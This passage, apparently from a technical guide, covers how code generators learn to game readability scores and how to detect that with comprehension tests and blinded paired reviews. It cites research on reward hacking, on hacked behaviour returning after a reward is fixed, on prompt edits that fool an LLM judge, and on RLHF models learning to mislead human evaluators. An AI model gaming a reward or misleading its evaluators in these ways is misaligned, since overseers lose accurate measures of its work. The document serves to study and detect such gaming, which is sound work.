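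Once the trick appears, how strongly training reinforces it depends on the other answers to the same problem. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, a hack and a correct solution both earned 3.5 points, while a program that compiled but failed earned 0.5. Suppose one of 16 answers is a hack and the rest fail. Under GRPO, which they also used, the hack scores 3.9 standard deviations above its group's average. If eight of the others are correct, it scores only 0.9 above. Training therefore reinforces hacks more strongly on hard problems. This may be why training on easy problems first led to an earlier onset of hacking than many other orders, since it concentrated the hard problems at the end. Orders the researchers chose with their simulator delayed onset by 97% on average compared with four ordinary ones.

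A trick also spreads faster if it works on many prompts. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning on these problems produced less hacking than the researchers had expected, and they suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another. Yet Deng and colleagues' Qwen 3 models did learn to hack in environments where one loophole was open on every problem. This may be because more problems rewarded the same trick, though the two projects differ in other ways.

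A generator can learn to game a fixed score much faster if it has already been fine-tuned on examples of cheating. Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheating examples between 5% and 20% while keeping the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples. In all three small models they tested, hacking began latest with the 5% share. When they removed every cheating example from the original set before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

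Fixing a flawed reward doesn't necessarily erase what the model learned from exploiting it. After step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of their model to the complete tests, and its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%. When they restored the flawed tests 80 steps later, the rate returned to 25% within 22 steps, whereas reaching that level had taken 164 steps the first time. A team that fixes a readability score and later brings back the old one should expect to have less time to notice the gaming.

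### Selection and editing work on different clocks

Best-of-n doesn't change the model, so the onset of gaming is measured in samples per request rather than training steps. If the 1-in-1,000 trick always gets the top score, best-of-16 returns it for 1.6% of requests and best-of-1,000 returns it for 63%. These rates stay the same however many requests the team makes, whereas training could turn the trick into the usual answer. With Kadam's Gemma models, the selected code passed fewer hidden tests as n grew, which shows that harm can appear at ordinary sample counts.

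An agent that sees its score while editing can use the feedback to find the trick by its next revision, rather than having to sample it by chance. It normally loses what it learned when the session ends, unless someone saves it in a prompt or the agent's memory.

Wahi describes a production system in which one revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge favored, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve. A single saved edit can thus produce gaming that takes reinforcement learning many steps to produce, and it affects every later task that uses the prompt. For such systems, the onset of gaming is better measured in prompt revisions than in training steps.

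### Whether these speeds carry over to readability

All three sets of coding onsets concern tests and puzzles. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacking the testing environment, such as by rewriting tests, from exploiting surface features, such as length and formatting. The redundant comments and tiny helper functions in Version B of the shipping code belong to the second category.

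The speeds would carry over only if a generator produced such padding by chance about as often as the models produced their exploits. It probably does so more often, since redundant comments are common. The padding would also have to work across prompts, and a comment that restates a line can go into almost any program. Both points suggest that gaming could start sooner than in the coding experiments.

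The reward for hacking would have to be similar too. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, a hack never received more reward than a correct solution, so it gained little where correct solutions were common. A readability score can rank Version B above the clearer Version C, which would reward padding even on easy problems. But if clear code usually scores just as well, padding may never become dominant.

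The largest difference is in the held-out measure. Rewriting a test leaves the answer wrong, and a complete set of tests can detect that in every sample at every step. A needless comment may slow a reader by a few seconds, and no team can have people read 256 functions at each step. A generator could therefore start gaming readability long before anyone detects it.

The rubric experiment with planted biases is closer to the case of a language model grading readability. Onset times varied substantially between biases, even though the researchers applied the same rule to each. A team that rewards comment density, short functions and a judge's rating together may see a different onset time for each.

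## Testing human comprehension on a sample of the code

Giving readers comprehension tasks on a sample of the generator's code is a small controlled experiment. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) groups the design choices in such experiments under code, tasks, readers and measurements. A poor choice in any of these can hide gaming or raise a false alarm. The evidence on these choices comes from general research on code comprehension and from studies of programmers using AI assistants, not from studies of generators trained to raise a readability score.

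### Choosing the code

A team first defines the population, meaning all the code the result should describe. This could be every function the generator added or rewrote in the past month, or all its answers to a fixed list of prompts at one training checkpoint. If readers will see only code that passes its tests, the team should also report how many answers failed.

The team then freezes the code and draws a random sample, because anyone who knew in advance which functions readers would see could polish those and neglect the rest. The team must also keep the results out of the reward and any later tuning, or the check is no longer held out.

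A simple random sample will often miss rare but important code. Suppose a generator wrote 1,000 functions last month: 800 short routine ones, 150 long routine ones and 50 that handle payments or permissions. A random sample of 30 has about a one-in-five chance of including none of the 50. A stratified sample draws from each group separately, for example ten functions from each, and the team weights the results by the groups' real sizes. If readers used to answer 80%, 70% and 70% of the questions correctly in the three groups and now answer 80%, 70% and 50%, the weighted average falls only from 78% to 77%. The team will notice the 20-point drop in the riskiest code only if it looks at each group's results separately. It needs more readers to tell a smaller drop from chance.

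Sorting code by size needs care because the generator controls the size. Version A of the shipping function has 11 lines and Version B has 28, excluding blank lines, so a 20-line cut-off would put two versions of the same rule in different groups. The team can avoid this by sorting by the size of the request or the length of the code the change replaced.

A result of 70% correct is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because it depends on how hard the questions are. Code that an earlier version of the generator wrote for the same prompts shows whether comprehension has changed, but other parts of the training may have changed too. To isolate the effect of the score, the team needs code that the same generator wrote without it. After reinforcement learning, that means a second training run with the readability term removed. With best-of-n, it takes almost no extra work, because the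 team can compare the winning answer with a random one from the same batch, as long as both pass the tests. For an agent that edits its own code, the natural comparison is its last working draft from before it saw any analyzer findings.

Human-written code is a good standard for what a team can maintain. But it may differ from the generator's code in age, purpose and length as well as clarity, so a gap in comprehension between the two is weak evidence about the readability score.

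### What each type of task measures

*Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno et al., 2021) reviewed 54 studies that compared different ways of writing equivalent code. Forty of them asked readers about the code, such as its output or purpose, and 15 had readers act on it, for example by fixing a bug or adding a feature. Nine relied on opinion alone, which would miss gaming that made code look clearer without making it easier to understand. More than a third of the studies exercised only one cognitive skill.

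The shipping function can supply a task of each main type.

| Task | What the reader has to do | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Give the fee for a non-member's order of 60 that weighs exactly 20 kg | 5 |
| Trace the execution | Say whether the program compares anything with 50, with 20, with both or with neither when the customer is not a member | Only with 20 |
| Explain the purpose | Say when an order ships for nothing | When a member orders at least 50 and the weight is 20 kg or less |
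| Locate a planted fault | Find the line that breaks the shop's rule | The line where "at least 50" has become "more than 50" |
| Make a small change | Let members with orders of at least 50 skip the weight charge too | Code that passes hidden tests, including a fee of 0 for a member's order of 60 at 25 kg |

Asking readers to predict the output is easy to score because there is one right answer. The inputs determine which misunderstandings the question can detect. For example, using an order of exactly 20 kg can identify a reader who overlooks the difference between "above 20" and "at least 20". But a reader can trace Version A to the right fee without realizing that the code gives members free shipping.

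A tracing question tests whether the reader can follow the steps that lead to the result, so it can expose a reader who guessed the output. But a wrong answer may reflect a gap in the reader's knowledge of Python rather than a problem with the code. In Version C, for example, the reader has to know that Python skips the second half of an "and" when the first half is false. The question also has to work for every version, so it can't be about the value of "fee", which would make sense only in Version A.

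Asking readers to explain the code's purpose tests whether they have grasped the whole rule. Version B should do badly, because the reader has to assemble the rule from four functions. With Version C, a reader can just repeat the comment. Free-text answers also need a judge. An answer key with one point each for the membership, the total and the weight limits the judge's discretion but doesn't remove it.

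To locate a planted fault, the reader has to compare what the code does with what it should do. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave this task to 35 students, academics and professional developers in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand, produced another with a language model, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in the first two methods and in a ready-made solution to the third by shifting numbers by one, reversing conditions or swapping arithmetic operators. They made sure the code still compiled.

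| Code under test | Faults found | Estimated seconds per fault | Share of marks that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 | 2.4% |
| Produced with a language model | 80.0% | 41.6 | 3.4% |
| Unseen before the test | 66.9% | 87.2 | 12.7% |

Results on the task clearly depend on how well people know the code, but part of this effect is memory. Participants said they had remembered the original for 59% of the faults they found in their own code, compared with 34% in the code they had produced with the model. A check for gaming should therefore use readers who have never seen the code. The readers in the bottom row come closest to this. They missed a third of the faults, so scores could still rise or fall with the quality of the code.

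Comments can reveal a planted fault. If testers change "at least 50" to "more than 50" in Version B but leave the comments alone, the comment directly above the faulty line will contradict it. The redundant comments would then help readers find the fault, although in real use a generator that restates its own code would probably repeat the mistake in the comment. To remove this clue, testers can change the comments to match the faulty line and give readers the shop's rule separately.

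Asking the reader to make a small change is the closest test to real maintenance, and it can expose poor design. In Version C, the reader only has to add "and not ships_free" to the weight condition. In Version B, the function that sets the weight charge doesn't receive the customer's membership or the order total, so the reader has to pass them in or rework the final function. None of the other questions about the shipping code would reveal this design problem.

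But a reader can understand the code and still fail to change it correctly. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022), a review of 95 experiments, says that fixing, refactoring and extending code all involve problem-solving that goes well beyond comprehension, and advises against such tasks when the aim is to measure comprehension in isolation. For a gaming check, it seems better to keep these tasks and report their results separately, since people read code largely to change it.

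The result can depend on the choice of measure. In *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments*, Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence on whether common measures of comprehension correlate with one another. Of the seven studies that qualified, five found no correlation between the measures they compared. Three of those five compared time with accuracy, but so did the two studies that found a correlation. Seven studies are too few to settle the matter, but a team that relies on a single measure may miss the aspect of comprehension that the generator has made worse. For padded code like Version B, explaining the purpose and making a small change look like the most useful pair of tasks, because both require the reader to understand how the parts of the code work together.

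### Producing questions at scale

Programs can generate some of the questions. One program can choose inputs near a function's limits, run the function on them and record the results as the answer key. Another can plant faults and run the tests to confirm that each fault changes the code's behaviour. Questions about the code's purpose are harder to produce because someone has to decide what counts as a correct explanation.

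Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had a language model write questions about newly written code. They asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game, a tic-tac-toe variant on a five-by-five board. Half worked with an agent that edited their code directly, and half with a chatbot that gave only generic snippets. Afterwards, the students answered up to 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions.

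Six of the questions tested recall. Students identified which names in a list occurred in their code, or which of two logically equivalent snippets was theirs. GPT-5.2 wrote the false options. The other six tested reasoning and came from templates. In one template, students see the function that draws the board and have to say what would happen if its loop left out the last row. GPT-5.2 found this function in each student's code and filled in the function's name and the altered loop. The question and its correct answer, that the code would no longer reach the bottom row, were the same for everyone. The researchers report designing 12 templates, but their appendix lists only six, one for each reasoning question.

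Fixing the answers in advance gave the model fewer chances to make mistakes. The researchers reviewed 40 reasoning questions from the study and found that all the answers were correct, although in one case the model had inserted the wrong function. They found one more such case in another 30. For the recall questions, the answer keys matched the students' code in 94% to 100% of the cases they checked, depending on the type of question and the group.

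The researchers also tested whether people could guess the answers by giving 12 recall questions to two students who had not seen the code. The students got 38% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that the wording contained no obvious clues, but two students gave too few answers to rule out a small advantage.

The no-code test also did not cover the templates, which look easier to guess. One is about the main purpose of a function, which is named "renderBoard" in both published examples. The correct option is that it keeps the displayed board in line with the game's current state. Another is about how a CSS rule selects the elements it styles, and anyone who knows CSS, the language for styling web pages, can answer it from the snippet alone. These questions may measure general knowledge as much as comprehension of a particular program.

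The students who used the agent recognized their own snippets 59% of the time, compared with 96% for the chatbot group. They scored 63% on questions about purpose, compared with 86% for the chatbot group, but the two groups scored almost the same on questions about the effect of a change (74% and 75%). If the researchers had asked only about changes, they would have concluded that the agent did no harm to comprehension.

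Balepur and colleagues then asked the students to make small changes, adding a new way to win, colours and a reset button. The two groups scored about the same, apparently because the agent users started with more complete code but understood it less well, and the two effects cancelled out. The same could happen with a generator whose code becomes more correct but less clear, so the team should give readers versions that behave identically before readers change them.

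The experiment compared two kinds of AI assistance rather than gamed and ordinary code, but one exploratory result bears on readability scores. Among the 27 agent users, those whose JavaScript had fewer lines and a smaller share of comments understood it better. Anyone who rewards comment density is assuming the opposite. The evidence is weak because the experiment did not randomly assign the amount of commenting, and two students said comments helped make their code easy to extend.

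### Running the test

No reader should see two versions of the same function, since someone who has worked out the shipping rule from Version A would already know the answer when reading Version B. A simple solution is to divide the readers at random into two groups. The first group reads the new generator's code for functions 1 to 5 and the comparison code for functions 6 to 10, and the second group does the reverse. Every reader then sees code from both sources, and every function is tested in both versions. The order of the functions should also vary, so that fatigue doesn't affect one version more than the other.

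The time limit should let most readers finish, but with little time to spare. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) set short limits for 20 computer science students, who each read six Java snippets of about 30, 45 or 70 lines. Students could use Gemini, Google's AI assistant, for three of the snippets. They had up to four, five or six minutes to read each snippet, depending on its length, and then between two and three minutes to answer four multiple-choice questions without the assistant. The questions covered maintaining the code, summarizing it, executing it mentally and describing its structure. The code stayed on the screen, but the limit discouraged students from waiting until the questions to start reading it.

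The questions were too easy. Students averaged 3.22 correct answers out of four with the assistant and 3.23 without it, and they got full marks on about half of the snippets. So many perfect scores leave little room for clearer code to improve scores. Piloting the questions with a few readers can help the team find and replace those that nearly everyone answers correctly.

White and colleagues also measured effort while the students worked. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button each time. People respond more slowly when their main task takes up more of their attention. Response times were 11.2% longer when students had the assistant, and still 6.9% longer during the questions, after they had lost access to it. Yet their own ratings of workload and difficulty showed no significant difference.

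With only 20 students, the ratings could have missed a small difference. Even so, the gap between felt and measured effort is a reason to time people rather than rely on their saying "this was easy to read." Like Balepur and colleagues, the researchers tested AI assistance rather than padded code, so it is still unknown whether padded code can also feel easier to read than it is.

The main test should not allow AI help. About a quarter of the students in that experiment said they let the assistant's explanations replace reading the code. If readers do that in a gaming check, the result depends on the assistant as well as the code. The assistant can also mislead them. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) found that AI explanations of code are often inaccurate or unclear. A team whose developers always read code with an assistant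 could add a separate group that does the same, but it should not merge the two groups' results. Readers should not be able to run the code either, because Python would give them the shipping fee at once. These rules are easier to enforce if every participant works on the experimenter's computer, in person or by remote access, as in the study by Oertel and colleagues.

Whoever scores the answers should not know which version the reader saw. Hidden tests can score small code changes, but free-text explanations may reveal the version. An answer that mentions "step_b" can only come from Version B, so someone should replace such names with neutral labels before scoring begins.

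The team should decide before the test how it will combine accuracy and time. Oertel and colleagues divided each participant's time by the number of faults found, and used the total time if the participant found none. A reader who gives up after two minutes without finding anything therefore scores 120 seconds per fault, which is better than the 240 seconds of a reader who finds one fault in four minutes. This may have affected few participants, but a generator that made readers give up sooner could appear to have improved. The researchers also plotted the share of faults found against the time elapsed, which avoids the problem. For questions, the team can plot the share of readers who have answered correctly after 30 seconds, after a minute and so on. If readers of two versions end up equally accurate but one group takes longer, the curves will show the difference.

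### Where the tasks go wrong

A question fails if readers can answer it from the names or comments alone. The comments should stay in the code, since good comments help make it readable. To find such questions, the team can give a few extra readers only the questions, and a few others the questions with the names and comments but no other code. If the first group does better than chance, the question or its answer options give too much away. If the second group does as well as people who see everything, the question tests only information in the names and comments. The question about when Version C ships an order for free would fail this second test, while the question about which numbers the program compares would probably pass. The team can keep some questions that fail the second test if it has checked that the comments are true.

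Readers who take part in several checks learn what to expect. In the 95 experiments covered by the 2023 review, Muñoz Barón and colleagues counted 18 mentions of learning effects as a threat to the results. Oertel and colleagues planted four faults in each of two methods and five in the third, so that participants could not stop searching once they reached a familiar total. Including some functions with no faults would also expose readers who mark lines at random. A practice question at the start lets readers get used to the format before their answers count.

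Learning is more of a problem when a team repeats the check during training, because improvement in the readers can hide a decline in the code. Using new readers each time avoids this, but a team may not have enough of them. It can also include old code from a fixed pool in every check, always choosing functions that the readers haven't seen. Suppose readers answer 70% of the questions correctly on both the old and the new code at the first check. At the third, they score 76% on the old code and still 70% on the generator's latest code. The readers have probably become more skilled, and without that improvement their score on the new code might have fallen by about six points.

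Many comprehension tasks cover too little code to reveal design problems. Oliveira and colleagues found that studies tend to test readers on code outside its context and rarely ask them to relate one solution to another. Oertel and colleagues tested single methods, and the longest snippets that White and colleagues used had about 70 lines. A generator could write functions that are clear individually but hard to understand together, and questions about one function at a time would not detect this. Some tasks should give readers the whole module and ask them which other functions a change would affect, or have them make a change that crosses several files. These tasks take longer, so it makes sense to use them mainly for the high-risk part of the sample.

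Readers also differ in skill, often by more than the versions differ in clarity. In the 2023 review, 37 of 49 pieces of evidence indicated that programming experience affects comprehension. If every reader sees code from both sources, much of this variation is removed from the comparison. A short skill test beforehand can account for more of the variation and help the team balance the groups. Balepur and colleagues gave students 12 multiple-choice questions on web programming, and the scores strongly predicted how well they later understood their code.

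Years of experience are a less reliable guide. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their own programming skill one point higher on a five-point scale needed 37% less time per fault, while each additional year of professional work was associated with about 5% more time. The sample was small, so the second figure may be due to chance, but it suggests that a team should not sort its readers by years of experience alone.

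Readers' skill can also affect which flaws a test reveals. Muñoz Barón and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether longer programs are harder to understand. All six results that supported an effect came from studies that included students, and every study with only experts found no effect. With 13 results in total, this is only a hint, but students might struggle with Version B's extra length when experienced developers would not, so a team should recruit readers similar to the people who will maintain the code.

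## Blinded paired reviews of two versions

In a paired review, a reader sees two versions of the same function side by side and judges which is easier to understand. The result is an opinion, whereas a comprehension test shows each reader only one version and records whether their answers are correct.

### Setting up the pairs

Each pair contains two versions of the same code that pass the same tests, one with a higher readability score. The lower-scoring version can come from the same sources as the comparison code in a comprehension test, such as a random answer from a best-of-n batch. The team draws pairs at random from all those whose scores differ, because hand-picked pairs could make the score look better or worse than it is.

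Each reviewer sees the two versions side by side in random order, without their scores or origin, and must choose one and give a reason. Ties aren't allowed, so reviewers can't avoid close decisions. If they see no difference, their choices should split about evenly. The reasons help the team interpret the result. A reviewer who picks Version B of the shipping function because "it has more comments" is reacting to a feature that raises the score, while one who writes "I could see when shipping is free" is at least claiming to have understood the rule. Several people should review each pair so that one person's taste doesn't decide the outcome.

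The wording of the question also matters. Robeyns and Aitchison asked annotators which snippet was of "higher quality", which could mean many things. "Which version would you rather have to change next week?" is closer to what a team wants to know.

Hiding a version's origin is harder than hiding its score, because after a dozen pairs reviewers may recognize the trained generator's habits, such as a comment above every line. An automatic formatter can remove differences in layout, but the comments and names must stay because they are part of what reviewers are judging. At the end, the team can ask reviewers to guess which version in each pair came from the trained generator. The blinding has failed if they are right much more than half the time.

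### Turning choices into a statistic

The main result is the share of pairs in which reviewers prefer the version with the higher score. A share near 50% means the score doesn't predict their preferences, and a share well below 50% means they tend to dislike what it rewards.

Suppose three people review each of 20 pairs, and the majority prefers the higher-scoring version in 15 of them. The sign test gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if each version were equally likely to win. The probability of at least k wins in n pairs is the sum of C(n, i)/2ⁿ for i from k to n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of n. For 15 wins in 20, this is 0.021, or 0.041 in a two-sided test, which also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction. For 13 wins, the two-sided figure is 0.26, so chance could easily explain the result.

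The test should count pairs, not individual votes. If the three reviewers always agreed, 13 of 20 pairs would become 39 of 60 votes, and the p-value would fall from 0.26 to about 0.03. But the extra votes would add no information about whether the score works on other code.

To detect gaming, the team needs to track how often reviewers agree with the score during training. If they agree in 15 of 20 pairs early on and 9 of 20 later, the score may have stopped rewarding what they value. A change this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so a real check needs more pairs.

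A team may also want to compare many versions of the same function, such as those from ten checkpoints, which produce 45 possible pairings. The Bradley-Terry model can rank all ten from only some of these comparisons. It gives each version i a strength sᵢ and assumes that reviewers choose i over j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). Software finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose 30 people review each pairing of the three shipping functions, and the score is the one that favors short functions and dense comments.

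| Pairing | Reviewers' choices | Odds | Version with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C against A | 20 to 10 | 2 to 1 | C |
| A against B | 20 to 10 | 2 to 1 | B |
| C against B | 24 to 6 | 4 to 1 | B |

Strengths of 4 for C, 2 for A and 1 for B fit these invented results exactly. The odds multiply, so the first two rows are enough to predict the third, and the model can therefore rank versions that nobody compared directly. Reviewers put B last although it has the best score, and they agree with the score in only 36 of 90 choices. One shipping rule is too little evidence to reject a score, so the team would repeat the comparison on many functions. The model also assumes that preferences form a consistent order, so it would fit badly if reviewers preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

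### What pairing removes

If reviewers rate one version at a time, a low rating may mean the code is unclear, the problem is hard, or the reviewer is strict. When one reviewer compares two versions that solve the same problem, difficulty and strictness affect both equally.

Indirect evidence suggests that comparisons are easier to predict than ratings. In *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026) reused the 50 methods from Scalabrino's team and the 100 snippets from Buse and Weimer. They trained models to predict either how readers had done on a single snippet or which of two snippets had the better result, with ties allowed. For each task, they compared the models with the better of two baselines, random guessing and always giving the same answer.

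When models predicted the average result across readers, 96.8% of those that compared snippets beat the baseline, versus 48% of those that judged snippets one at a time. The best average improvement over the baseline was 159.8% for comparisons and 33.4% for single snippets. Individual developers' results were harder to predict. Comparison still did better in 48 of 70 combinations of model and measure, but some simple models fell below the baseline.

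Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers prepared the data. They rounded the averages for single snippets, in some cases to a yes or no, but compared the unrounded averages in the pairs. Pairing also turned 50 methods into 2,500 training examples. The researchers worked out the winner of each pair from readers' results on single snippets, so no reader had compared two snippets directly.

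The snippets in these pairs also did different things, so a model could often predict correctly by detecting that one method solved a harder problem. That clue is missing when both versions do the same job, so the outcome of a real paired review may be harder to predict than these figures suggest.

### How far reviewers agree

Two surveys by researchers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, seem to conflict on whether developers share an idea of readability. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2024), 390 programmers labelled 120 Java snippets written by ChatGPT as readable or not, with each person labelling about seven on average. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14 overall, 0.04 among beginners and only 0.16 among advanced developers, so experience helped little.

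In *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues then asked ten developers who had all worked on the same codebase to rate 30 of these AI-generated snippets from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for readability was 0.78, which suggests good agreement. The ICC was similar for structure (0.81) and nesting (0.80) but lower for naming (0.67).

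The two statistics measure different things. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the amount expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If most labels are the same, people will often agree by chance, so alpha can be low even when they rarely disagree. In the larger survey, the majority called 93 snippets readable and only 16 unreadable. If 85% of all labels were "readable", two raters would agree by chance 74.5% of the time, and an alpha of 0.14 would mean that they agreed about 78% of the time.

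The ICC is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between snippets rather than from differences between raters or random error. It can describe the ratings of a single rater or the average ratings of a group, which are more reliable. If 0.78 is the ICC for the average of all ten developers, the ICC for one developer would be about 0.26.

The researchers think a shared background contributed to the gap between 0.14 and 0.78, but they also suspect that the many missing ratings in the larger survey lowered its alpha. The surveys also used different rating scales, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of background alone. A team should measure agreement on its own pairs.

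Reviewers can also disagree with themselves. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Vitale and colleagues in which 20% to 30% of readability judgements were inconsistent, even for the same developer. Showing a few pairs twice, with left and right swapped, would reveal how often this happens. Random inconsistency pulls the result towards 50%, so it can hide a real preference or make a decline harder to see. Even high agreement doesn't guarantee comprehension, because a team may share a taste for heavily commented code.

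### Why reviewers shouldn't see the score

In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) tested whether a displayed score changes how people judge code. They analyzed results from 43 software engineering students in Germany, who each worked through three Java methods of equal cognitive complexity. Each method had an invented understandability score next to it, on a scale from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). One randomly assigned group saw a 4 for every method, and the other saw an 8. Neither the students nor the researchers knew who was in which group.

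For each method, the students worked out what the code returned for five inputs and what its documentation said it should return. They then rated the method's difficulty from 0 to 10. The ratings for the three methods added up to 15.40 on average in the group that saw a 4 and 20.83 in the group that saw an 8, a large difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. But a combined measure of speed and accuracy averaged 0.37 in both groups. The false score changed how difficult the students thought the code was, with no detectable effect on how well they understood it.

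This is a strong argument for blinding, because reviewers who see the score may agree with it whether or not it is any good. The students rated the code after working through it, so even careful reading didn't protect them. But the experiment had no group without a score, so it can't show whether the low number, the high number or both shifted the ratings. It also tested ratings of single methods rather than choices between two versions, where a visible difference might weaken the effect.

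### When reviewers prefer code they don't understand

The main objection to paired reviews is that people may prefer a generator's code without understanding it any better. In Scalabrino's experiment, roughly three in ten claims of understanding were wrong. De Silva and colleagues used the same data to compare how many readers claimed to understand each method with how many of those readers then got at least one of three questions wrong. In 731 of the 1,225 pairs of methods, the method that more readers claimed to understand also had more of these mistaken readers. This figure overstates the problem, because only readers who claimed to understand a method could be counted as mistaken, so more claims meant more chances for error. Even so, a choice based on the feeling of understanding could often favor the wrong version.

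*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can widen the gap between approval and quality. The researchers studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. In the programming part, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on contest problems. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval.

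Ten students with Python experience then judged programs written before and after this training, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for programs written after training, although the share of correct programs barely rose. Their error rate increased from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that both models got wrong, they accepted 47.9% of the trained model's programs, compared with 29.6% of the original's. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the extra errors weren't due to carelessness.

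The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, which made their logic harder to follow. The students relied more on their own tests, but these programs often passed all of them, while the original model's incorrect programs usually failed the first test. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full tests but all of the evaluator's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full tests and was easier to reject. When the researchers rewarded a model for passing the full tests instead, its mistakes misled people far less often.

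This study is relevant to paired reviews because it shows that a generator can learn to satisfy the checks people use without improving what those checks are supposed to measure. With a readability score, those checks might be a quick look for comments and short functions. The evidence is indirect, because the students judged whether single programs were correct and the reward did not involve readability. Someone asked to choose the clearer program might well have rejected the trained model's.

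Later work has found similar problems in generators and in readers, but no known study has looked for both at once. Beigi and colleagues' larger model learned to pass a partial set of tests while failing the complete set, and White and colleagues measured extra effort in readers who didn't report feeling it.

### Asking questions before the choice

A team can respond to this objection by making reviewers answer a comprehension question before they choose between the versions. The team needs to plan the order carefully, because a reviewer who has worked out one version would already know the answer for the other.

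One solution is to show each reviewer only one version at first. A random half see the higher-scoring version and the rest see the lower-scoring one, and each reviewer answers a question about that version within a time limit. Reviewers then see both versions side by side, in random order, and choose the one they prefer. Only answers given before the second version appears count towards comprehension, so each pair provides a small, fair comparison of comprehension as well as a preference.

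Gaming would be most worrying if reviewers preferred the higher-scoring version but answered questions about it more slowly or less accurately. In the shipping example, reviewers might prefer Version B for its comments, yet those who saw it first might take longer to work out a member's fee. If reviewers preferred the lower-scoring version and also understood it better, their preference alone would reveal the score's failure. If they understood both equally well, their preference could still matter to the team, but it wouldn't show a gain in comprehension.

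The team should report every reviewer's choice, and then report separately whether reviewers who answered correctly chose differently. If Version B confuses people, counting only the reviewers who answered correctly would exclude many of those who saw B first and keep the ones who understood it.

The question also has to require reading the code. Wen's students did plenty of work on each program, but running tests let them avoid following its logic. No known experiment shows that answering a question first makes people's choices more reliable. The surest benefit of adding a question is that the team no longer has to rely on those choices alone. Questions also take more of the readers' time, so a team might add them to only some of the pairs.

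### Language models as cheap reviewers

Having a language model compare thousands of pairs can cost less than a few hours of reviewers' time, but its judgements may agree poorly with people's. Ouédraogo and colleagues built CoReEval, a benchmark that tests how well language models judge readability. They had ten models rate 656 snippets one at a time, under many prompts and settings, and compared the results with existing human ratings.

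| Language | Correlation with human ratings | Rated readable by models | Rated readable by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 0.25 | 68% | 49% |
| Python | 0.02 | 71% | 55% |
| CUDA | 0.00 | 49% | 16% |

In Java, an older readability model based on code features did slightly better than the language models, with a correlation of 0.31. The language models were also too generous, but this matters less in a paired review, where a constant bias doesn't change which version wins. A correlation near zero is more serious because the judge then ranks the snippets almost independently of people's opinions.

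The models' explanations focused on the surface of the code. Comments, naming, indentation and structure made up 82% of the features they mentioned, while clarity made up less than 8%. This may be partly because the prompt listed most of these features. When the researchers asked about features that developers consider important, mentions of nesting rose from 12% to 85% of the explanations of ordinary Java code. Yet the average error across all the code stayed at about one point on a five-point scale, so a judge can give better-sounding reasons without judging more accurately.

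The models in CoReEval, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now old. In April 2026, De Silva and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off, which of two snippets was easier to understand. It was much better at predicting readers' confidence than their full comprehension. It beat the baseline by 42% at predicting which snippet more readers claimed to understand, but by only 6% at predicting the one for which more readers answered all three questions correctly. Newer models, or the same model with reasoning turned on, might do better.

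The same experiment contains evidence of order bias. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, so a judge that ignored order would make as many mistakes in one as in the other. In the 731 pairs where readers' confidence pointed to the more misleading method, the language models chose incorrectly about 66% of the time when that method came first and about 77% when it came second. The answers hardly changed when the researchers repeated the same prompts, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. A team can ask the judge about each pair in both orders and count a win only if it picks the same version both times.

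A judge may also favor longer code, so the team should control for length, as Kadam did. The team can check whether the judge's preferences hold among pairs of similar length, though this will exclude some of the padded code it most wants to catch.

To test whether the judge is biased towards surface features, the team can make two copies of a function that differ in only one such feature, such as comments that restate each line. If the judge consistently rates the commented copy higher but readers answer comprehension questions no more accurately with it, the judge is favoring comments that don't help readers. The same test works with longer names or extra blank lines. These tests take little effort, and the team should repeat them whenever it changes the judge or its prompt.

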